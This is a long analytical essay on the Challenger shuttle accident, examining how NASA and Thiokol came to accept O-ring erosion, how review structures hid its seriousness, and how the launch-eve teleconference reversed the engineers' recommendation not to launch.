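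The flight's deepest erosion was 0.038 inches, well within the 0.090-inch standard, but Boisjoly thought the damage was much more serious than its depth suggested. Gas flowing around a ring that has not yet sealed removes rubber far faster than a jet striking a sealed ring, so the ring must seal before it loses too much material. A limit on depth could not show how close the joint had come to failing to seal in time.

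In February Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made gas more likely to get past the rings, and that the next flight might behave the same way. It called the condition undesirable but acceptable. It also noted that the launch had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely. At the top-level review, the stated reasons for flying were that the rings' exposure to the gas was brief and that there was a backup ring. Marshall had formally stopped counting on that backup two years earlier, but many of its managers still believed the second ring would work except in the worst combinations of part sizes.

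Thiokol then tested the belief. Its engineers squeezed O-rings between metal plates and pulled the plates apart about as fast as the joint opened. A ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. The joint finished opening in about 0.6 seconds, so the result cast doubt on the backup ring even in mild weather. Russell reported it to Marshall in August 1985. He thought the backup ring would seal if needed in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, but had only a slight chance after 330.

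Ten days later Thiokol and Marshall briefed Headquarters on the seals. They recommended reducing the movement of the field joint as soon as possible, because it lacked a good secondary seal. They also advised that it was safe to keep flying the existing design, as long as each joint passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch and met certain conditions on cleanliness and fit.

### The ring that never sealed

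The seventeenth flight launched on 29 April 1985, with its joints at 75°F. On 25 June, after the eighteenth flight had also flown, engineers in Utah opened the seventeenth flight's left nozzle joint and found that gas had eroded the primary O-ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary by 0.032 inches. In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, a Thiokol engineer recalls fearing the same failure in a field joint, especially in the cold.

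A result so far outside the prediction could have discredited it. Mulloy argued that it did not, because the 0.090-inch limit applied only to a ring that sealed, and this one had apparently never sealed, a fault the low-pressure leak check had missed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, objected at the hearings that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint should have come under suspicion too. Mulloy answered that the field joints already had the higher-pressure check.

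His explanation kept the limit in place by treating the worst case as outside its scope. On 2 July he presented the problem to Level I as closed and gave, for the first time, a rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary ring. An event that should have been impossible under the old limit had led NASA to accept a wider range of damage.

The twenty-second flight, launched on 30 October, came back with a nozzle O-ring eroded by 0.075 inches, which Mulloy reported as within previously accepted experience. Apart from the ring that never sealed, no O-ring on any earlier flight had lost that much. The next worst had lost 0.068 inches, and the Presidential Commission could find no reference to that damage in any flight review. If Mulloy meant damage on earlier flights, the new erosion was within experience only because of the ring that had failed completely. He may have meant the predicted maximum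 of 0.090 inches, but the Commission reports that engineers had by then lowered it to 0.070.

Under such a standard, a flight that resembles an earlier one always passes, however bad the earlier one was. Each safe return adds its damage to what is known to be survivable. Vaughan told Retro Report that NASA had "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk", and this is the clearest example.

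Damage became more frequent, and NASA accepted more kinds of it, from scarring of the primary ring to gas passing it and finally to erosion of the backup. The depth of erosion, however, did not increase steadily. It showed no trend in the field joints, where the first case was the worst and erosion on the last flight before Challenger was only 0.004 inches deep. In the nozzle joints, depth rose roughly until October 1985, with many exceptions.

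### A test that added to the damage

Thiokol and NASA understood what caused part of the increase. Marshall had raised the leak-check pressure over time to make sure the air would blow through the putty. The air left holes in the putty, and hot gas then passed through them to the O-ring.

Thiokol's Russell suggested in April 1984 that the higher leak-check pressure might be raising the chance of erosion, and he and Mulloy both told the Commission that they had understood the connection. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights when the check used 50 pounds per square inch and on 88 percent when it used 200. For field joints, the Commission wrote that more than half of the missions checked at 200 pounds had gas damage, but its own list shows six of 15, compared with one of the first nine flights.

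The trade made some sense, because a ring that had definitely passed its check and then eroded a little looked safer than an untouched ring that might not seal at all. But it also made erosion an expected by-product of careful work. Having an explanation for the holes made the damage easier to accept, even though Thiokol had not yet worked out how the putty behaved under the check. In March 1985 Marshall staff were still complaining that Thiokol had not supplied the data on this that they had requested in December 1983.

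### What a safe flight was worth as evidence

Vaughan objects to Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches to Russian roulette because NASA's confidence rested on engineering analysis as well as on safe returns. She is right that the engineers calculated and tested, but the problem is how much weight they gave to the safe returns.

Suppose that every flight with an eroded O-ring had carried a 1 in 20 chance of destroying the shuttle, a risk no one at NASA would knowingly have accepted. There would still have been a 54 percent chance that twelve such flights in a row all returned safely. The unbroken run of successes before Challenger could therefore rule out a joint that usually failed, but it was almost no evidence against one that failed once in 20 or 50 flights.

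Engineers can revise a standard without normalizing deviance. New machines rarely behave exactly as their designers predicted, so engineers have to learn from flights. The shuttle's heat and pressure loads were new, and some unexpected wear was probably harmless. A revision is sound when it rests on an understanding of the cause that doesn't depend on the last flight having gone well, and when someone still compares current practice with the original requirement. The 0.090-inch limit partly met these conditions in 1984, because Thiokol had a physical explanation of the jet and had tested a damaged ring, but the "within experience base" rationale met neither.

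NASA also had a chance to study the effect of temperature before the shuttle first flew. In 1980 a NASA committee on the shuttle's readiness recommended full-scale motor firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F, to verify the field joint. NASA replied that the tests already done or under way were sufficient. Had it run the firings with joints assembled as they would be for flight, engineers could have compared the January 1985 damage with test results instead of a record of lucky flights.

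### The culture of production

Vaughan uses the production of culture to explain how people came to believe that the joint was safe enough. In her account, nothing outside the group disturbed that belief because of the culture of production, her term for the wider pressures that made compromises between safety, cost and schedule seem an ordinary part of the job.

Some of these pressures were political. The White House and Congress cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program and judged the program's success by its efficiency, so NASA had to launch often and cheaply to keep its funding. It planned to reuse Thiokol's steel cases for up to 20 flights each. Launches rose from two in 1981 to five in 1984 and nine in 1985.

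A manager on the booster project told Vaughan in 1992 that the staff were "just getting buried under all this stuff" and working overtime to finish the procedures required for the next flight. The O-ring record supports his account. Marshall held its first review for the seventeenth flight four days before the sixteenth launched, so reviewers could not consider the damage from the sixteenth. With flights a few weeks apart, decisions to accept damage increasingly relied on evidence from older flights, while the boosters with newer damage had not yet been opened.

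Money also affected which problems seemed serious. In another 1992 interview in Vaughan's article, a booster manager said he spent far more time each day on the boosters' parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachutes failed would sink and be expensive to replace. "On the joints, we were just eroding O-rings," he said. "That didn't have serious economic consequences." Hindsight may have affected his memory, but he had little to gain by inventing something that makes him look so bad.

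Vaughan had assumed that engineers resisted all this on grounds of safety, until a NASA manager told her, "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike." She found an explanation in research on the profession. Technical schools and university programs, with money from corporations and government, train engineers to work in large hierarchies, where they expect tight budgets and deadlines, respect for rules and deference to rank. Their specialised skills make it hard to change employers and make them loyal to the one they have. They learn to look for a solution that is good enough, since the best one is rarely affordable.

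Vaughan's interviews and the government transcripts contain traces of each habit. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was not "of that grade structure". The chief engineer of the booster project told her that the joint "was not the best design, we thought", but that nobody was calling the vehicle totally unsafe. He said a redesign took money and time, so anyone who wanted one had to show that the existing part was unsafe to fly.

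Under NASA's procedures, the contractor was supposed to show that its hardware was ready, but once the joint had an accepted history, anyone who doubted it had to show that it was not ready.

The culture of production is the hardest part of Vaughan's explanation to test. Engineers with the same training and budget did stop launches, sometimes for months, and the booster engineers were among them, so the pressures were not strong enough to push through every launch. They seem instead to have discouraged people from reopening questions that an earlier review had settled. On this reading, O-ring damage was accepted mainly because of precedent, and the wider culture explains why precedents were so hard to overturn.

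NASA also had options between grounding the shuttle and leaving the joint alone. In August 1985 Thiokol submitted 43 possible designs for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structural design, warned that some of the long-term solutions would take several years. In the meantime, he urged using thicker O-rings and thicker shims to tighten the joint. He later explained that Thiokol had not adopted the thicker rings because they would not fit safely in the joints it assembled at its factory, and because some people feared inspectors would confuse two rings of nearly the same size. Using different rings in different joints would have been inconvenient, but people who believed the joint was dangerous would surely have put up with it.

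### Fine-tuning the odds

The management scholars William Starbuck and Frances Milliken published part of this explanation eight years before Vaughan's book. In *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), they argued that repeated success and gradual acclimatisation to problems changed how likely people at NASA thought they were to succeed again. Engineers and managers had partly inconsistent goals, and both were trying to learn from experience. Their repeated adjustments to the system lowered the chance of success until something serious failed.

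The leak check fits this description well. Each increase in pressure was a sensible response to a real problem, but it made erosion more common. Fine-tuning also explains how competence can get an organisation into trouble, since only people who are good at keeping a system running can keep adjusting it for years.

Vaughan's account overlaps with theirs on the effect of success, but she also explains how one success influenced the next decision. NASA recorded its confidence after a good flight in a signed risk assessment with a number attached. The next review could cite that assessment even if the confidence had faded or the manager who held it had left. This helps explain why the same decisions kept recurring even as the people making them changed, a pattern Vaughan found striking.

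The two accounts differ more sharply over engineers and managers. Starbuck and Milliken treat them as groups whose different responsibilities pull against each other, while Vaughan found that they made their decisions about the boosters together. The difference matters for preventing a repeat. If the trouble came from managers wearing down the engineers' safety margins, giving engineers a veto should have helped. If Vaughan is right, the engineers would probably not have used a veto on any flight before Challenger, because they would have written the case for flying themselves.

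## Vaughan on how NASA's structure hid the seriousness of the problem

The engineers who worked on the boosters came to accept O-ring damage, but NASA also had people whose job was to question their judgment. Four levels of management reviewed every flight, safety offices checked the engineers' work, and outside panels inspected the program from time to time. None of them stopped the flights, and Vaughan attributes this to structural secrecy.

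Vaughan writes that "everyone knew about the recurring O-ring damage" and that what mattered was how they defined the risk. Under structural secrecy, the people who pass information on don't believe the problem is serious, and the people who receive it can't easily find out that it is. This differs from concealment, in which someone knows a problem is serious and keeps that from a person who ought to know.

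At a flight review in July 1985, Jesse Moore, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, heard about the seventeenth flight's eroded O-rings and about the higher leak-check pressure that was supposed to prevent a repeat, and he left with the matter closed. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody told him that Marshall had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints and that all four had eroded. Apparently, nobody reminded him that the field joint officially had no backup seal either. He knew about the damage and roughly how deep it was, but not what it implied. The Commission concluded that Moore was "not being intentionally deceived" but was "obviously misled".

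### Mixed, weak and routine signals

The engineers saw the damaged flights one at a time, months apart. Vaughan argues that each one seemed less of a warning at the time than the whole series does in hindsight. She sorts these signals into three kinds.

Signals were mixed when damage alternated with good results. The twelfth flight, in August 1984, came back with erosion in two joints, but the thirteenth and fourteenth had undamaged rings, and Thiokol and Marshall noted this at later reviews. The next flight, in the cold of January 1985, had the worst leakage past the rings of any flight until then. An apparent fix made a good result even more reassuring. After Marshall blamed the low-pressure leak check for the ring that never sealed, the nineteenth flight returned with no erosion. Managers reported this at three successive reviews, the last at Level I on 15 August 1985. The twentieth flight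 launched twelve days later and lost 0.064 inches of a nozzle O-ring.

Weak signals came with a reason to think that they would not recur. Thiokol's warning about cold in February 1985 lost most of its force because the company also described the weather as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Such cold returned within a year. The remark could just as well have supported a temperature limit, since a rule against launching in record cold would have had almost no drawback if such cold never returned.

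Other signals came to seem routine because they kept recurring. Eight of the nine flights launched in 1985 came back with at least one O-ring eroded or marked by heat. After the accident, Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, went through the flight review reports. He told the Commission that a 1984 review had given figures for the erosion, an early 1985 review had referred back to those figures, and later reviews had mentioned only another instance that was "not of concern". His summary leaves out the July 1985 review, at which Mulloy showed four charts on the ring that never sealed, but otherwise fits the record.

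Vaughan had found the same three kinds of signal in her research on couples who separate, where the partner being left notices too late. She takes this as evidence that the pattern is general. The categories could also be too easy to apply, since people can describe almost any warning they failed to act on as mixed, weak or routine afterwards. The categories are more useful if they predict which warnings will get through. The damage on the seventeenth flight was far outside anything seen before, and that warning did get through, leading to a launch constraint, a briefing at Headquarters and a task force at Thiokol. But the flights went on, so weak signals can't be the whole explanation.

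### Two pages and ten minutes

NASA designed the Flight Readiness Review as an adversarial process, open to all, in which engineers would attack each other's risk assessments. Vaughan found that this happened at the lowest tier, where people argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top review, the assessment had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes and no longer contained the conflicting data or the doubts.

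The Commission reprinted the O-ring charts from each review, which makes it possible to follow this process for the damage of January 1985:

| Date in 1985 | Review | Presentation of the O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | First motor review | Preliminary description of the field joints, with the nozzles not yet opened |
| 8 February | Booster review, for Mulloy | Detailed briefing, 26 charts |
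| 12 February | Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office | Slightly condensed briefing, 18 charts |
| 14 February | Marshall's centre director | One chart |
| 21 February | Level I, Headquarters | Two charts |

Mulloy received the long briefing on 8 February and gave the short one thirteen days later. Some cutting was unavoidable because more than 700 shuttle parts shared the boosters' criticality rank, and 26 charts on each would have come to more than 18,000 charts.

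Sometimes information about joint damage had disappeared entirely by the time a review reached Level I. In June 1984 Thiokol prepared charts on the eleventh flight's erosion for Marshall's centre director but did not present them, and nobody mentioned the damage at Level I ten days later. On 2 December 1985 a chart at the booster review described erosion in both nozzle joints on the twenty-third flight. Two days later Mulloy described the rings' performance as "within experience base", and on 11 December Level I heard that the flight had no anomalies.

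The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) complained that NASA was circulating "too much information, often with little or no discrimination in its importance". This is consistent with Vaughan's argument that NASA's structure hid the seriousness of the problem, because senior managers depended on other people to decide which information mattered. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problems.

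Condensing the briefing doesn't explain all the errors, though. Both the 26-chart briefing and the 18-chart version described the secondary O-ring as a redundant seal, two years after NASA had formally stopped counting on it. A senior official who had seen all 26 charts would have learned of the warning about cold, but would also have been falsely reassured about the backup seal.

### Safety staff who depended on the engineers

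NASA's safety, reliability and quality assurance offices were supposed to provide a separate view. After many hours of testimony, the Commission was surprised to realise that no witness had mentioned them or described a safety engineer approving or objecting to a decision about the joint.

Vaughan's explanation is that these offices relied on information from the people they were meant to check. Marshall's office also worked for those people. NASA had declared the shuttle operational after its four test flights and apparently expected it to need less checking. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as launches became more frequent.

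Wiley Bunn, who ran that office, gave testimony that only partly supports Vaughan. He said that his staff had the data on O-ring damage but had never put it together, and that if they had, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Nobody in the understaffed office did this standard analysis, which is a failure of the office itself as well as of the structure around it.

The office also helped spread an error, because its problem reports kept giving the field joint's old rating of 1R, which implied a working backup. The contractor-run tracking system at Marshall still showed that rating on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Managers who relied on these records had good reason to believe in a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on.

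The clearest case of structural secrecy is a change to the reporting rules in March 1983. Until then, project managers at Level III had to report problems with flight-critical hardware, and any trends in them, to the program office at Level II. The new rule covered only hardware that several projects shared or that connected one project's parts to another's. The change came from Martin Raines, Johnson's director of safety, reliability and quality assurance, who had helped write NASA's 1981 paper on acceptable risk. In May 1986 he said he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational.

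Every month in 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent a list of open problems to many people, but not to Aldrich's office or the safety directorate at Johnson. One copy went to an engineer in Johnson's flight control division. A safety contractor at Johnson received statistics about the problems but no descriptions of them. Raines had acted openly and gone through the proper channels, but as a result the program office no longer received regular information about safety problems in the boosters.

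The one remaining channel was the log of in-flight anomalies. Aldrich found that the booster project had not logged O-ring erosion because it did not class erosion as an anomaly. If he was right, the gradual acceptance of the damage had prevented the report that would have alerted outsiders. But Bunn told the Commission that Marshall did consider erosion an anomaly, in which case Marshall should apparently have reported it. The Commission allowed for an innocent mistake, since the sample forms sent out with the 1981 instruction came from the test flights and managers might have thought that the 1983 change replaced the instruction.

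This kind of gap also occurred outside the booster program. Challenger's crew took off planning to land at Kennedy, without knowing that a wheel brake had failed badly on the previous flight. Marshall's booster managers weren't responsible for the orbiter's brakes, so a habit of secrecy in their office can't explain why the crew didn't know.

### Outside panels

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the 1967 Apollo spacecraft fire. It had up to nine members, no more than four of them from NASA, and its staff were NASA employees. Its legal duty was to review the safety studies and operations plans that NASA referred to it. It had followed the shuttle since 1971 and had looked at the brakes, the tires, the motor nozzles and a new lightweight motor case. The Commission found no sign that the panel had ever examined the booster joint's design or its damage in flight.

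Vaughan, who in 1988 interviewed 18 people officially responsible for safety oversight, argues that outside regulators had the independence that NASA's own safety staff lacked. But they inspected only at long intervals, and NASA told them about a problem only if its engineers had already defined it as serious. The engineers had not defined O-ring erosion that way, so the regulators' independence did little good.

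NASA also once had a Crew Safety Panel of engineers, project managers and astronauts from several centres. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it into another group that did not take over its members or its work.

The House committee, also an outside overseer, had approved the shuttle's funding for years. Its members admitted that they had perhaps taken successful flights as a sign that NASA's planning was sound. They had drawn much the same conclusion from success as the booster engineers, but without the engineers' calculations.

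### Why more layers did not help

Each level of the Flight Readiness Review mainly checked whether the level below had finished its work and vouched for it. Reviewers at Headquarters did not test O-rings or take boosters apart. To object, they had to doubt the contractor, the project office and the centre director, usually based on a chart or two that those same people had supplied. Vaughan concludes that the reviews "ratified" the practice of flying with O-ring erosion when they should have reversed it.

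Suppose each of four reviews had an even chance of noticing a serious flaw. If every review started from the original evidence and made its own mistakes, the chance of all four missing the flaw would be 1 in 16. If the last three considered only the first one's conclusion, the chance would be close to 1 in 2. The extra reviews would catch almost nothing, but their signatures would make it look as though four groups had examined the flight.

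The House committee found that weaknesses in the motor's testing and certification had persisted despite reviews by expert panels from the manufacturer, from NASA and from outside. It warned that NASA could not prevent a repeat unless it could explain how this had happened. One plausible explanation is that the panels depended on the same source of information.

The top level did order a review of the seals in 1984, and in August 1985 it asked for the detailed briefing on erosion. But both times it relied for answers on Marshall and Thiokol, the organisations whose judgment was in doubt. After the August briefing, Mulloy asked to close the 1984 order.

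The Commission recommended a central safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's Administrator. NASA created one and brought in George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to run it. This dealt with the problem of safety staff working for the people they checked, but it did not by itself give them their own data. They might still have to depend on the project's engineers to learn what went wrong on the last flight.

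### Did managers withhold the information?

The Commission placed more blame on individuals, and criticised Marshall's managers for an apparent habit of keeping serious problems, such as the launch constraint, to themselves. When asked whom he had told about the O-ring concerns, Mulloy answered, "Everyone, sir," and said the flight review record would confirm it, but the record for Challenger's last flight did not. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, acknowledged that he had decided not to take the launch-eve dispute to Level II. The House committee thought he might have violated NASA's review policy by not reporting it to Moore.

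The managers did omit this information, and in Reinartz's case one identifiable person made the decision. Whether the omissions amount to concealment depends on what the managers believed. A week after engineers found a ring that had never sealed, Mulloy told Level I about it. A manager who wanted to hide the joint's problems would be unlikely to have volunteered the worst of them so quickly.

Level I heard that the nineteenth flight had come back without O-ring damage, but it did not hear about erosion on the eleventh, sixteenth, eighteenth or twenty-third. Timing explains some of these omissions, because reviews for one flight often took place before engineers had opened the boosters from another. It doesn't explain the omission in December 1985, when the booster project had already described the damage at a lower-level review. Managers who honestly thought erosion was unimportant might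 well have left it off a crowded agenda, but they would have had less reason to report its absence. That they did report it suggests they preferred to pass on good news, whether or not they realized it.

Aldrich's complaint fits Vaughan's account better than the Commission's. In the summer of 1985, Headquarters and Marshall discussed the seals directly and left out his office, Level II, which stood between them in the chain of command. Marshall also arranged to buy new motor casings for joint tests with money that did not pass through Level II. Aldrich said that if he had controlled that budget, he would have known something was wrong. Marshall was hardly hiding the problem, since Headquarters was discussing it and handling the money, yet Aldrich, who managed the whole program, missed it.

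### The House committee's diagnosis

The House committee held ten hearings with 60 witnesses and could search the Commission's entire database. It agreed with most of the Commission's findings, including that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns about temperature. But it concluded that the underlying problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, rather than poor communication or inadequate procedures, as the Commission's findings implied.

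The committee noted that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management. Nobody suggested grounding the fleet, and NASA chose to keep flying during a 27-month program of corrections. The reviews for Challenger's last flight had followed the established procedure, and the launch decision rested on a faulty engineering analysis of how the joint sealed. The safety offices had never challenged that analysis, which made matters worse.

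The briefing of 19 August 1985 is the best evidence that condensing the information was not the main trouble. Thiokol showed Headquarters 55 charts on erosion, compared with two in February. If condensation had been the main trouble, the full account should have changed minds, but the flights continued. Vaughan reasonably answers that the charts came with the engineers' own conclusion that flying was safe, so Headquarters received more data but no independent interpretation of it. Even so, the officials could have asked someone else for one.

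The committee also concluded that engineers had recognised the problem early enough to redesign the joint, and that schedule and cost had taken priority over safety. These two findings are closer to the charge of amoral calculation than to honest error, although the committee did not show that anyone had knowingly traded safety for schedule or cost.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

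The House committee's explanation and Vaughan's differ most clearly over people who had the complete data. If poor technical judgment was the main fault, as the committee concluded, those people should have made the same mistake as everyone else. They mostly did, since the engineers closest to the joint wrote the case for flying. If NASA's structure was the main fault, as Vaughan argued, outsiders who got a proper look should have been more alarmed than insiders. The 1984 warning from George Morefield, the outside engineer who compared the joint with the Titan rocket's, is some evidence that they were. On this evidence, poor technical judgment explains how the mistake began, and structural secrecy is a good explanation of why it lasted so long. But one outsider is a very small sample, and the August briefing shows that information alone was not enough to correct the mistake.

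A note, draft or private remark in which a manager rated the danger higher than he did in his official report would prove that he withheld information. The unused charts from June 1984 are a good place to look. A record of why Thiokol did not present them might show that the agenda was full, that people agreed the erosion was trivial, or that someone wanted to avoid questions. Each reason would favour a different explanation.

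After publishing its report, the Commission received a videotape of Mulloy's presentation to Level I on 21 February 1985. Comparing it with a tape of the longer review nine days earlier would show whether Mulloy left out any doubts raised there.

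## The disputed decision on the night before the launch

For years, Thiokol's engineers had helped make the case for flying with eroded O-rings, but on the evening of 27 January 1986 they argued against launching Challenger. A few hours later, Thiokol recommended the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident and Vaughan agree on most of what happened in those hours but explain it very differently.

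### The afternoon

NASA started the discussion at about 1 p.m., after crosswinds had ended that day's launch attempt. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster motor project at Marshall, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the cold forecast and what it had said about cold after the January 1985 flight. The manager phoned Utah, where Robert Ebeling gathered Roger Boisjoly and other engineers for an hour. Ebeling later recalled that they were adamant, because the forecast was "way below our data base".

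That Marshall invited Thiokol to object counts against the idea that it knowingly gambled, since a manager determined to launch whatever the danger would hardly have done so. It also fits Meiksins's suspicion that Thiokol kept its doubts to itself until its customer asked.

Ebeling then called Allan McDonald, the director of Thiokol's booster motor project, who was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald obtained a forecast of 22°F overnight and 26°F at the planned launch time of 9:38 a.m. He told Ebeling to bring in Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, and to have the engineers recommend a minimum launch temperature. He wanted this to be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

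On a first conference call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol favoured delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, understood this as a recommendation to delay. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into. Lovingood advised him to include Marshall's director, William Lucas, in the next call and to alert Arnold Aldrich at Level II. Reinartz and Lawrence Mulloy told Lucas about the concern in his motel room at about 7 p.m., but Reinartz did not recall passing on Lovingood's advice, and nobody told Aldrich about the concern.

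### The case against launching

The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, with 34 people in three places. Fourteen were at Thiokol's plant in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Huntsville and five at Kennedy, including Mulloy, Reinartz and McDonald. They had a telephone line and faxed copies of Thiokol's charts, some of them handwritten. Lund said his staff were still making charts while they sent the first ones. Nobody from Level I or Level II took part.

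Boisjoly argued that cold could delay a ring's seal beyond the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, because the rubber would be harder and the grease around it thicker. He compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack where a sponge should go. He reused, word for word, a chart from the August 1985 briefing in Washington. The chart had justified continuing to fly on the grounds that a ring could seal within those 170 milliseconds. His flight evidence was the launch of January 1985, the coldest so far, after which he had seen jet-black grease between the rings of two joints, covering arcs of 80 and 110 degrees.

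Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also got past rings in October 1985, when the joints were at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the January leak had been much worse. When others pressed him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and he knew only that the change was "away from goodness". He and Arnold Thompson had been trying since October to get more data on how quickly cold rings spring back.

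Lund then recommended not launching until the O-rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the January 1985 flight. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who signed Thiokol's flight certifications, for his view. Kilminster said he could not recommend launching against the engineers' advice.

### Marshall's reply

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation. During the call, he also said that he would not launch if the contractor advised against it. He later testified that he had said "somewhat appalled" and had been referring to how Thiokol interpreted some of its data.

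Mulloy argued that NASA had accepted since 1982 that the joint depended on a single seal, and that nothing in Thiokol's data changed the reasons for accepting it. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. People later quoted him as saying, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy accepted that he might have used some of those words, but he believed that only people at Kennedy had heard them. When investigators asked Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in Utah, how the April remark and Hardy's comment had affected him, he said they had not made much difference to his thinking. He did not deny hearing the April remark, but his answer is too vague to show that it was heard over the teleconference.

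The 53°F limit was easy to attack. It came from the coldest flight so far, which also had the worst leak in a field joint, so the shuttle had survived that temperature but nothing showed it was safe. Thiokol had also fired four test motors on the ground without a leak, with the rings at a calculated 47 to 50°F. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) explain the choice by saying that the engineers wanted no launches at all until someone had found and fixed the fault. In their account, the engineers had lost that argument with NASA in August 1985, so they fell back on the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown.

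A participant gave this explanation 16 years later, and it fits poorly with Thiokol's August advice to keep flying and with Boisjoly's 1986 testimony. The engineers more likely chose 53°F because they had no data from flights below that temperature.

Mulloy's position also had a weakness. He had repeatedly cleared flights because the damage was within the experience base. Thiokol was now applying the same kind of test to temperature. Mulloy told the Commission that the engineers had advised against moving outside "that experience base", and the forecast was 27 degrees colder than any temperature in it. He could reply that his test had concerned damage and that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature, but he had still accepted precedent as a sufficient reason to fly while not accepting its absence as a sufficient reason to wait.

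### The caucus

At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. According to Mulloy, McDonald spoke for the first time just before the break. He asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that if gas got past the primary ring, the secondary ring would be in position to seal. Hardy took this as support for launching.

McDonald then spent the break arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz for a delay. He understood that Thiokol was supposed to have qualified the motor for temperatures between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because several hours of extreme cold would barely change the temperature of so much propellant, even if it chilled the seals. He could see why NASA questioned the 53°F limit, but not how it could accept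 a recommendation to fly below 40°F. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if something went wrong. The Utah line was on mute, so his colleagues there heard none of this.

Boisjoly testified that Mason opened the discussion in Utah by saying that the company needed to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again on a pad, but stopped when he saw that he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed photographs of the blackened grease and also gave up. Mason then asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat".

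Lund, Mason, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, the head of Thiokol's space division, settled the matter among themselves. Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. They thought the remaining disagreement required a judgment of the kind managers should make.

The four gave two main reasons for launching. The first was that a primary ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst earlier case and still seal. That figure fits the erosion of January 1985, but the margin was closer to two and a half times the worst erosion in a field joint, which occurred in 1981. The second reason was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

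Neither reason addresses Boisjoly's worry that a cold ring might seal too late or never. A margin for erosion is little evidence that a ring will seal in time. The secondary ring would be just as cold, and his chart had warned that if the primary ring was slow to seal, the joint might be open too far for the secondary to work. In relying on the secondary ring, the managers assumed that it would work in the cold, which Boisjoly had questioned.

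### Nobody objected

The line reopened at about 11 p.m. Kilminster said the cold was a concern but the data were inconclusive, and he recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed. Mulloy and Hardy both testified that nobody did. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed a copy and faxed it at 11:45.

This silence seems to have meant something different in each place. In Utah, Boisjoly thought he had done all he could. He told the Commission that he would never deny managers the right to take an engineer's advice and then decide for themselves. At Kennedy, McDonald had already made his objections to Reinartz and Mulloy in person, and he made them again after the call. The people in Huntsville had heard Thiokol recommend against launching, go off the line for half an hour and return to recommend launching. They had no way of knowing that Thompson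 and Boisjoly had protested during the break.

Vaughan found that this ignorance lasted for years. Neither NASA nor Thiokol ever brought all the participants together after the accident to review that night, and until the participants read her manuscript, they knew only what had happened at their own location and on the call. Her idea of structural secrecy fits this case well, since a mute button was enough to hide how strong the opposition was.

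After the call McDonald gave three reasons to cancel the launch: the effect of cold on the O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and heavy seas that were driving the booster recovery ships back towards shore. He was told that the decision was not his concern. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich and discussed the ships and the ice but not the O-rings. Mulloy defended the omission by saying that the O-rings were a Level III matter and that Level III had resolved it. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the Commission, told him that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot.

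Lucas learned of the outcome at about 5 a.m. He was told that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching below 53°F, and he saw Kilminster's fax. He testified that he would have objected had he known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. He had an interest in saying so after the accident, but his account is plausible because the fax contained Thiokol's conclusion without the dispute behind it.

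On the morning of the launch, a team inspecting the pad for ice measured the boosters with an infrared thermometer and read about 25°F on the left one and about 8°F near the bottom of the right one, where the joint later failed. The team did not report the readings because NASA had no launch rule about surface temperature. The 8°F reading may well have been wrong, since the Commission later put the coldest part of the failed joint at about 28°F. Even so, someone should have asked why two boosters on the same pad differed by 17 degrees.

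### Who had to prove what

Boisjoly and McDonald largely shared the Commission's view that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a customer. In *Roger Boisjoly*, a teaching resource based on his account, Patel and Sarin call this part of the story "A Management Decision Overrides a Recommendation not to Launch".

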